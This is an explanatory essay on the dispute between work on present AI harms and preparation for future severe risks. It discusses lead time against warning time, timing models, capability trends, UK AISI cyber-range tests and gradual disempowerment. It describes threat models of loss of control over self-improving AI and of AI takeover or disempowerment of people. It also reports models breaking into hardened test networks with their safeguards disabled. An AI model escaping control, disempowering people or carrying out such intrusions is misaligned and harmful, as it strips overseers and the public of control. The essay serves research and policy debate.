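# Long-term AI safety and present harms: the case for preparing early and the case against

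## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. People who work on it disagree about which harms should come first. Some give priority to present harms, the damage AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes and injury to vulnerable users. Others worry more about future severe risks, the large-scale harms they expect from more capable AI, and think work against those risks has to start now, while the systems are still weak enough to learn from. Some researchers hold both views. The dispute is over how to divide limited attention, money and skilled people.

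A standard example of a present harm is the software that American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it mistakenly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Crawford and Calo discussed this result later that year in *There is a blind spot in AI research*.

The most discussed future risk is loss of control. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described a worry among staff at the leading AI companies that the technology is improving faster than they expected, will soon be able to improve itself, and will then be much harder to predict or control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Nobody can check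 his estimate the way anyone with the court records can check the sentencing software's errors, and much of the dispute is about how far such an estimate should guide spending today.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As developers release stronger models, a safeguard they built for one frontier model may soon have to work on a more capable one. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which safeguards a model must have, based on its dangerous capabilities. For instance, it might require tighter security around any model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

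Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers who study present harms often understand the term differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, explain that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the system's objective represents. A hiring program that does exactly what a prejudiced employer wants is well aligned in the control sense, but an ethics researcher would call it a failure.

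### The four premises of early preparation

The early-preparation argument is the claim that safety work must begin on weaker systems because it will be too late to start once severe risks are plain. It needs four premises:

1. More capable AI systems could do severe harm.
2. Defences take longer to build than the warning time allows.
3. Work on weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.
4. The cost to work on present harms is smaller than the gain.

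Evidence that capable systems could do severe harm would include tests of what current models can do, incidents in which systems broke through their limits, and detailed accounts of how a capability would cause harm. Testimony from insiders is weaker evidence. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, yet called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that the insiders report their colleagues' beliefs honestly, but doubted that they know much about the world beyond their technical work. Marcus has also never seen a careful account of how a superintelligence (an AI far smarter than people) with a motive to take over would manage to kill every human being. This is a serious objection to forecasts of extinction, but a weaker one to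 the premise, which requires only severe harm. Marcus agrees that AI carries many real risks.

The claim about timing compares lead time (L), which is how long a defence takes to develop, test and put into use, with warning time (W), the interval between the first clear sign of a danger and the harm itself. If a defence needs five years and the sign comes two years before the harm, anyone who waits for the sign will be exposed for three years, or L − W. For the defence to be ready when the harm arrives, work has to start at least three years before the sign, when the evidence is still weak. This is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. The history of past safeguards would help to estimate L. The growth of task horizons, the length of task in skilled-human working time that a model completes half the time, is relevant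 to W. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence suggests that L is long but gives no estimate of it. Some dangers may give no clear sign. A slow-building risk grows through many small steps, none of them alarming alone, until it is hard to reverse.

Carry-over is the degree to which a safety method or habit developed on weaker systems still works on stronger ones. The risk researcher Baum (2016) gave two examples that make it plausible. A drone programmed to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence designed to trade on the stock market should not attack people. In both, designers have to stop a machine from doing damage while pursuing another goal, so progress on the drone might help with the superintelligence. But the resemblance could be shallow. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term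 and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) reported a common view among researchers on general AI that building broadly intelligent systems differs in kind from building narrow ones. If that is right, lessons from narrow systems may not apply well to general ones. The direct test is to apply one method to increasingly capable models and see where it stops working.

The last premise concerns what early work takes away from other work. It is challenged by the distraction hypothesis, which claims that attention to future severe risks reduces attention to present harms. Researchers could check this claim against budgets, staffing, news coverage and the record of legislation. The gain from early work is harder to measure. It is roughly the probability of the severe harm, times its size, times the share of it that the work would prevent. Someone who puts the probability at one in ten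 and someone who puts it at one in a million will disagree about the gain even if they agree on every budget figure. Baum described futurists who think any nonzero probability of AI killing everyone makes the subject worth attention, because the loss would be so large. Their critics think a probability that nobody can estimate is a poor reason to move money away from people whose injuries are on record.

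### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Much of the literature calls present harms "near-term" and future severe risks "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that writers use this pair of words for at least four different contrasts, sometimes switching between them within a single definition:

- **Capabilities:** does the concern relate to current AI systems or to much more advanced ones?
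- **Impacts:** are the effects on society immediate, or do they fall much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- **Extremity:** does the researcher care about effects at every scale, or mainly about the very largest?

Each is a spectrum, and a risk can sit at the "near" end of one and the "long" end of another. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of injustice that current algorithms help to perpetuate, whose effects on inequality could be very long-lasting or irreversible. A University of Cambridge article, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, describes a version in which algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies combine to lock in far more extreme global inequality. Compared with the court software and loss of control, this example shows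 how little the two labels convey.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reoffending scores | Current systems | Immediate | High: investigators can count the errors | Grave for the defendant, limited in total scale |
| Locked-in inequality | Current and somewhat better systems | Build up over decades | Middling: the parts are visible, the lock-in is a forecast | Whole societies |
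| Loss of control over self-improving AI | Much more advanced systems | Disputed: from a few years away to never | Low | Possibly everyone |

Locked-in inequality is usually classed as a "near-term" issue because current systems contribute to it, but it may well take the longest of the three to develop. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect issues like this, which fit neither the near-term nor the long-term cluster.

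The labels also lead people to misidentify what they disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument had never depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

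The timescales in this dispute have also shortened. In 2016 Baum wrote that superintelligent machines "may be decades or centuries away", and Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years off did not deserve attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced AI, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Future severe risks still include harms that may be fifty years away, but the most prominent warnings now concern harm that would fall mostly on people already alive.

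This removes one old source of disagreement. Baum's 2018 paper traced much of the concern about advanced AI to the ethical view, now known as longtermism, that future lives count as much as present ones and that there could be far more of them. People can worry about a danger ten years away without holding that view. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, pointed out that appeals to future generations are an inefficient way to alarm people about something that would also kill them and everyone they know. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *x risk mitigation does actually require longtermism*, defends the older link. It argues that "existential risk" covers more than extinction, including the permanent lock-in of bad values, and that such outcomes count as catastrophes only when measured against humanity's long-term potential. That may be right about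 the term, but the argument for preparing early requires only severe harm, and the deaths of people now living would meet that standard.

Nearer dates do not make the forecasts more certain, and Marcus flatly rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030. If the insiders are right, the shorter timeline is also a problem for the early-preparation argument, because a defence that takes a long time to develop may already be late.

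### How the two camps formed

Concern about future AI is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that self-improving machines would far surpass human intelligence. Early forecasts of human-level AI then failed, and most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems. Some avoided the subject of human-level AI because they feared losing their respectability. In the 2010s deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, began to produce striking results, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a wide audience. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared this concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

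In October 2016, after helping to organise White House workshops on AI, Crawford and Calo complained that hypothetical scenarios had dominated public debate while hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were adopting systems without an agreed way to assess their lasting effects. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although they were at high risk, because the hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care and so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for studies of a system's effects on everyone it touches, from design through to regulation. Their examples make a good case for that research, but Crawford and Calo did not measure whether concern about superintelligence had taken anything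 away from it.

Baum named the camps "futurists", who want attention to go to radically transformative AI, and "presentists", who want it to go to existing and near-term AI. He found it ironic that the principle that all lives count equally moves people to oppose racial bias in sentencing, yet moves some futurists, who apply it to future lives too, to treat that bias as a minor issue. Baum proposed instead to distinguish people who build AI for its own sake from people who care what it does to society. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also called the split a mistake. They argued that policies, research directions and collaborations developed now could shape long-term outcomes. This carry-over is broader than the technical kind, since a working regulator may be useful later even if no algorithm is. They also argued that researchers on immediate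 problems could use the other camp's forecasting. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the gap*, borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

The disagreement became a public fight in 2023. An open letter called for a pause in AI experiments, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sætra and Danaher (2023) described outrage among AI ethicists at the attention going to existential risk. They named Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji among the critics, some of whom saw the warnings as a distraction from known harms.

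Research papers show more separation between the two camps than anger. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to grade how far each paper in a similar collection engaged with the other field. The model classified 95.4% as "disengaged" and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation". Some of that disengagement is probably ordinary specialisation, since a researcher writing about a fairness metric has little reason to discuss superintelligence. Neither result shows that one camp's growth has harmed the other.

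The dispute flared up again in autumn 2026. Days after OpenAI's leaders had voiced alarm, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks published their warnings, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Marcus argued that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the AI companies richer and more powerful. Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accused AI companies' leaders of lobbying to regulate themselves and called the result regulatory capture. In November, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, interviewed in Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, made the milder complaint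 that doomsday hype was drawing attention away from more immediate problems.

Ten years earlier, the best-known warnings came largely from philosophers, cosmologists and celebrities. Now they come from people who build the systems and stand to profit from them, which is why much of the recent argument is about motive. Coxon insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and Coxon's resignation makes that more believable. Neither Lennard's criticism nor the argument for preparing early depends on motive. Talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects even if every speaker were sincere, and a self-interested executive can still be right about how long a defence takes to build.

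## How much lead time safety work needs

Nobody can directly test the premise that defences take longer to build than the warning time allows, because nobody has yet built a complete defence against a future severe risk and measured how long it took. Researchers have instead asked which kinds of work lose value when delayed and which gain value.

### Which work should come first

In July 2014 the philosopher Ord asked, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, when an hour of work against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) does the most good. One reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that a different risk mattered more,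 that policy would have been a better approach, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later tools might also have made the same work much easier.

Against this, Ord gave four reasons to work early. Course setting means finding out whether effort is going in the right direction and changing it if not, and an earlier correction improves more years of work. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as training or political influence, which people can use for longer if they acquire them sooner. Growth is work that produces more workers or money later. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred extra hours of work in future, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning that its stages must follow one another, so adding people late does not speed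 it up much.

Serial depth bears most directly on lead time, and it was the factor Ord was least certain about. The business examples he knew took a couple of years at most. If safety research resembles them, someone who expected the danger in 2040 did not need to start on technical defences in 2014.

Ord expected a long wait. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading researchers it was 2050. He guessed that, with AI that far off, specific research could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value.

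Events since then fit the guess fairly well. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, did not exist in 2014, so anyone working on the safety of a particular kind of advanced AI had to guess how it would be designed. Efforts to grow the field did better. In a later essay, Ord recalled meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance that Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. This example was chosen in hindsight, so it shows that such efforts can succeed but not how often they do.

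Ord allowed for some specific early research, which could show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic respectability or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. Such research is valuable mainly for its effect on later work. His analysis therefore supports starting early on a field of safety research, but not on most of the particular defences it might one day need.

### What changes when the date is uncertain

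Ord's advice suits a danger about thirty years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that the danger might come much sooner, and that this strengthens the case for direct work now. He gave three reasons: people do not know when they will face each risk, extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future. If the danger comes early, before many others have had time to work on it, today's researchers will have done a large part of the total work, and each of them will have mattered more.

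The mathematics starts from ignorance about difficulty. Suppose a problem might need ten units of work, or a thousand, or a hundred thousand, and nobody knows which. Then each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it: going from 10 units to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort x, and one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1/x. To get the value of that unit, multiply by p, the probability of facing the problem at all:

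value of one more unit ∝ p / x

In an example with invented numbers, the danger comes either early, after people have put in 10 units of effort, or late, after 100.

| | Early danger | Late danger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total effort before it arrives | 10 | 100 |
| Value of one more unit | 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 | 0.8 / 100 = 0.008 |

The late danger is four times as likely, yet a unit of work aimed at the early one is worth two and a half times as much. Work on the early danger is worth more whenever p / 10 is greater than (1 − p) / 100, where p is the probability that the danger comes early. That is true when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. This threshold depends on how much the effort will grow. If only 20 units would go into the problem before a late danger, the threshold would rise to 1/3, and with the probabilities in the table an extra unit would be worth more if aimed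 at the late danger.

Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to AI, with "soon" meaning within twenty years of 2015 and "later" meaning in the fifty years after that:

v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × n(soon) / n(later) × r(later) / r(soon)

Here v is the value of a little extra work and p is again the probability. The term n measures how relevant today's work will be, which accounts for Ord's nearsightedness, and r is the total resources the problem will receive before anyone needs the answer. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the "soon" problem came out about three times as valuable.

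That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried a growth model with the opposite assumption, in which effort grows exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the danger arrives. The arrival date then drops out, and what counts is h, the amount of work people have already done on each problem:

v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × h(later) / h(soon)

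With medians of 0.22 and 3, this gives 0.66, which makes work on the "later" problem about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

The individual estimates varied too much for either result to determine how to divide a budget. Using the lowest estimate for every term in the direct model gives about 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. The formulas are more useful for showing what would change the conclusion. If someone now thinks AI is as likely to come by 2035 as in the fifty years after, and keeps the other medians, the direct model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both favour work aimed at early arrival. But the other medians are more than ten years old, and safety research has grown a good deal since then.

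Cotton-Barratt compared kinds of work on existential risk only with each other, because he saw no good way to weigh them against more ordinary benefits. His results may help a safety funder choose between projects, but they give no reason to take money from a study of biased hiring software.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that people should plan for the whole range of forecasts instead of choosing between short and long ones. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. Even forecasters known for early dates are less certain than they sound. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely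 single year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all mental work, but put the chance of it happening by then at only 27%.

Given this much disagreement among experts, Ord recommended hedging by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. Ministers may be tempted instead to adopt whichever date is most convenient. Ord compared this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. He wanted governments, universities and civil society to hedge more, though he suspected that specialists in AI risk might already be hedging too much.

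People who plan only for transformative AI arriving soon may be wrong to neglect work that takes many years to produce results. Founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department achieves little in three years but can achieve a great deal in fifteen. Ord gave the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. He also guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's possible arrival. If transformative AI arrives late, companies, governments and technologies would also be different by then, which is a reason not to tailor slow projects too closely to the world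 of 2026.

The book calculation is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They meant, roughly, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone differs from Ord's, and the forecasters published in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors. If they are broadly right, though, a five-year project begun today may well finish too late, and much of the useful slow work is work people began years ago.

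### Lead time against warning time

The best-known measure of how fast AI is changing comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks were largely in software, and the best public models tested could complete ones of up to 27 hours. If that rate held over a two-year safety project, the length would double about 6.7 times, growing roughly 100-fold to 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A team that designs a safeguard around today's models might therefore find that models have changed so much by the time it finishes that the safeguard no longer works.

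The result depends heavily on the trend assumed. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the long-run doubling time at about 196 days. At that rate the horizon would grow only about thirteenfold in two years, to some 350 hours, or nine working weeks. The systems would change a lot during the project either way, but the slower rate would leave considerably more room to adjust.

Critics also doubt that these measurements describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from METR's measurements were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant and task length doubled every 3.6 months, AI performance on real work would reach the benchmark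 level about eighteen months later. Naam found that the gap was widening, which would make the delay longer.

Cost is another reason for caution. In December 2025 Ord found moderate evidence in METR's figures for earlier models that the hourly cost of using them was rising along with their task horizons. At the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $350 for each hour of human work it replaced, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord suspected, however, that the price data for OpenAI's models were too high. If costs keep rising, a capability will appear in tests some time before many people can afford to use it.

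Both objections are reasons to expect a longer warning time for any danger that requires AI to do long, messy jobs reliably and cheaply. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, where an attacker can fail many times and needs to get in only once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how well models carry out those attacks by testing them on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range representing a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December the two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these in every completed run.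 An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

Zero Energy was a more realistic target than the April network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an enterprise network whose security design had passed a review. The institute had planted no way in, so the models had to find their own. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so the worry about expensive agents is largely irrelevant here. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

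The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. The results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The interval from April to December is also not strictly a warning time, because it is the time between two test results rather than between a warning sign and a harm.

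Still, less than eight months passed between the first success against a weak network and repeated success against a hardened one. An organisation that began replacing its old systems after the April result, and needed a year to do it, would have had about four months of work left by then. The specialists who built the test also misjudged how long it would last, so plans based on a predicted warning time should probably allow for the same mistake.

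AI may now be shortening the warning time further by speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

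Faster research could also shorten lead times. In 2014, Ord gave as one reason for waiting that people would later have better tools, and AI that can do research is such a tool. Whether it helps overall depends on whether it speeds up safety work more than the development of stronger models. If it halves both the lead time and the warning time, the shortfall halves too. If it speeds up model development but safety work still has to wait for human judgement, new laws or the replacement of old equipment, the shortfall grows.

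### Acting on weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says the evidence dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Officials who act early may choose measures that are ineffective or harmful, and such measures can be hard to remove.

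The evidence is slow to arrive partly because of how science works. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares scientific institutions to courts, which exclude some kinds of evidence even when it is informative. This strictness lets people with very different starting assumptions agree on the facts, but it takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning, something like a scientific consensus formed about eighty years later.

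Researchers can test a new AI model in weeks, so agreement about what current systems can do should come much faster than agreement about the climate did. Agreement about systems that do not exist yet is harder. Seeing a problem early also does not guarantee that acting on it early is wise. Someone who read Arrhenius in 1896 and set out to prevent the warming he predicted would have found it extremely hard to foresee what would help, since they had no modern solar panels and little idea which industries would matter.

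Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute, thinks the world has to act before several basic disputes about AI's future and safety are resolved. His October 2026 essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and said that people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. He did not claim that the figure was precise, but used it to reflect how open those disputes remain. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

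If Irving is right about the disputes, the warning time for this danger is close to zero, because the sign that would convince everyone comes with the harm or after it. Ord similarly predicts in a 2026 essay that uncertainty about when transformative AI will come is unlikely to clear up until it is upon us, when only crude responses will be left. This is a good argument against waiting for full agreement, but it is weaker support for the 50% estimate, since open disputes are also compatible with a probability of 5%. The difference matters a great deal when the proposed measure is as expensive as a pause.

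A pause gives researchers more time by postponing the danger, whereas most safety research shortens the time needed to build a defence. That makes a pause attractive to someone who thinks the necessary research is slow and cannot be hurried. It would do much less good if researchers needed access to the stronger models to make progress.

### Later chances to intervene

Someone who prefers to wait can answer that AI development will pass many checkpoints, such as new model releases, published test results, accidents, and responses from courts and legislatures. On this view, people at each checkpoint will know more about the danger than they do today and will still be able to change course. Missing a chance to act in 2026 would then do little harm, because there would be another in 2027.

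The value of starting now depends on how much could still be achieved by starting later. Suppose, for illustration, that starting today would prevent 30% of some future harm and starting at a later checkpoint would prevent 25%. The gain from starting early would then be 5 percentage points, not 30. Starting later could even prevent more harm, since people closer to the problem may see it more clearly and choose a better defence. The gain approaches the full 30 points only if no later checkpoint leaves enough time to do anything useful.

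How much safer several checkpoints are than one depends on whether they fail independently. If each of five checkpoints has an independent 50% chance of stopping the danger, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But they may fail for the same reason. If competition between companies prevents action at the first checkpoint, it may well prevent action at the other four. In the worst case, all five fail together and the danger gets through half the time, as it would with a single checkpoint.

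A checkpoint helps only if somebody understands what it reveals. AI tests are quickly becoming too easy for new models. In January METR noted that even its updated task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and models completed the UK institute's hardest range much sooner than its builders expected. Outside assessors also depend on companies for access and for permission to publish. A risk that builds slowly may have no obvious checkpoint.

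Any response also has to come before the situation changes again. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task horizons will grow about tenfold while a legislature spends a year passing a law. The law may still be a good one, particularly if it does not depend on how capable the models are, but a rule that names a specific level of performance will probably be out of date when it takes effect.

The cyber tests offer some support to both sides. April's result worked as a checkpoint. The institute saw a new capability, built harder tests and detected the next advance by the end of the year. It could do so because it already had skilled staff, access to unreleased or unrestricted models and a working relationship with the national cyber authority. Relying on checkpoints therefore still requires early preparation. People have to build the tests beforehand, decide which results should lead to which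 actions, and give someone the authority to act. Most of this is what Ord called course setting, and people can do it without knowing which defence will turn out to be the right one.

### The price of starting too early

Preparing for the wrong problem wastes time and can also damage credibility. Cotton-Barratt considered someone working on a danger that has, say, a 1% chance of arriving soon. In the other 99% of cases the work will look foolish afterwards, even if it was a sensible bet, and few people want to spend twenty years on something like that. He thought fear of looking foolish probably led people to give early scenarios too little attention. But he also warned that if a large movement appears confident that AI is coming soon and it does not come, people may stop listening before the more likely, later danger arrives.

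Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of the *AI 2027* scenario and much of the press treated it as a firm prediction. If that year passes without dramatic change, critics may dismiss the whole subject, including forecasts that always gave a wide range of dates. Researchers who expect to need public trust in 2035 have a reason to be careful about the dates they give now.

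Early mistakes can last longer in law than in research. A researcher who picks the wrong problem can change jobs, but a badly aimed requirement may stay in force for years, tying up inspectors and giving the public a false sense of protection. Mistakes are easiest to correct when the investment is in general-purpose resources. If a government trains people to evaluate AI models because it fears biological weapons, it can move many of them to cyber security if that turns out to be more urgent. It can't repurpose a rule written around one model design that developers have since abandoned.

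## How harms can build up slowly

People can date their discovery of a danger to a failed safety test or a serious accident. When a risk builds slowly, they may never have such a date, because nobody has a strong reason to stop at any particular step. This makes the warning time hard to measure.

### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or does damage that humanity can never repair. The usual example is a superintelligence that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

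Kasirzadeh illustrated the second route with an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals steal identities through household appliances, constant surveillance has taught people to censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments cannot organise a joint response, partly because people no longer trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Preventing that attack would have left society just as fragile and exposed to the next one.

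One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and pointed to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most of what it disrupted recovered, so it gives little support to the idea that a collapse would be permanent.

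Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh saw this as a reason to build better monitoring and simulate how the harms interact, but did not establish where the critical thresholds lie. This is a serious gap, because without a threshold officials cannot tell how close society is to danger.

### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how harm could build up gradually without an attacker, a hostile AI or a final shock. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised a similar concern earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He worried that AI would make society much better at pursuing what it can easily measure, such as a fall in reported crime, than what people actually want, such as safety, and that people would slowly lose the ability to correct this.

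The argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

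In the economy, AI first becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more work. Companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. If the workers' share falls towards zero and nothing replaces their wages, their preferences will have much less effect on what companies produce.

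As AI provides more of people's news, entertainment and companionship, culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread among themselves would not have that limit.

A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Each loss of influence also makes the others harder to reverse. For example, voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend some of that wealth lobbying against those laws and shaping public opinion. At the end of this process, people can no longer control resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to secure even food and energy.

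Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because output and living standards could both be rising.

The weakest step is probably the one from losing work to losing power. Pensioners do little paid work yet have a lot of political influence. But they live in countries that depend on other people's labour, and no country has yet tried doing without it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh's scenario and this one, points out that both also assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose ground. Mass unemployment or unrest might well interrupt that progress.

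### Accumulation, delay and lock-in

These accounts combine three mechanisms that can also occur separately. Accumulation means small harms add up or multiply. Delay means the harm becomes visible long after its cause. Lock-in means people can no longer feasibly reverse the harm. Litter, for example, accumulates, but people can see it right away and clear it up. A single dose of a slow poison causes delayed harm without accumulation.

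A small calculation shows why lock-in matters so much. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of some irreversible harm, and that the years are independent. The chance of avoiding it for 30 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, so the chance of suffering it is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

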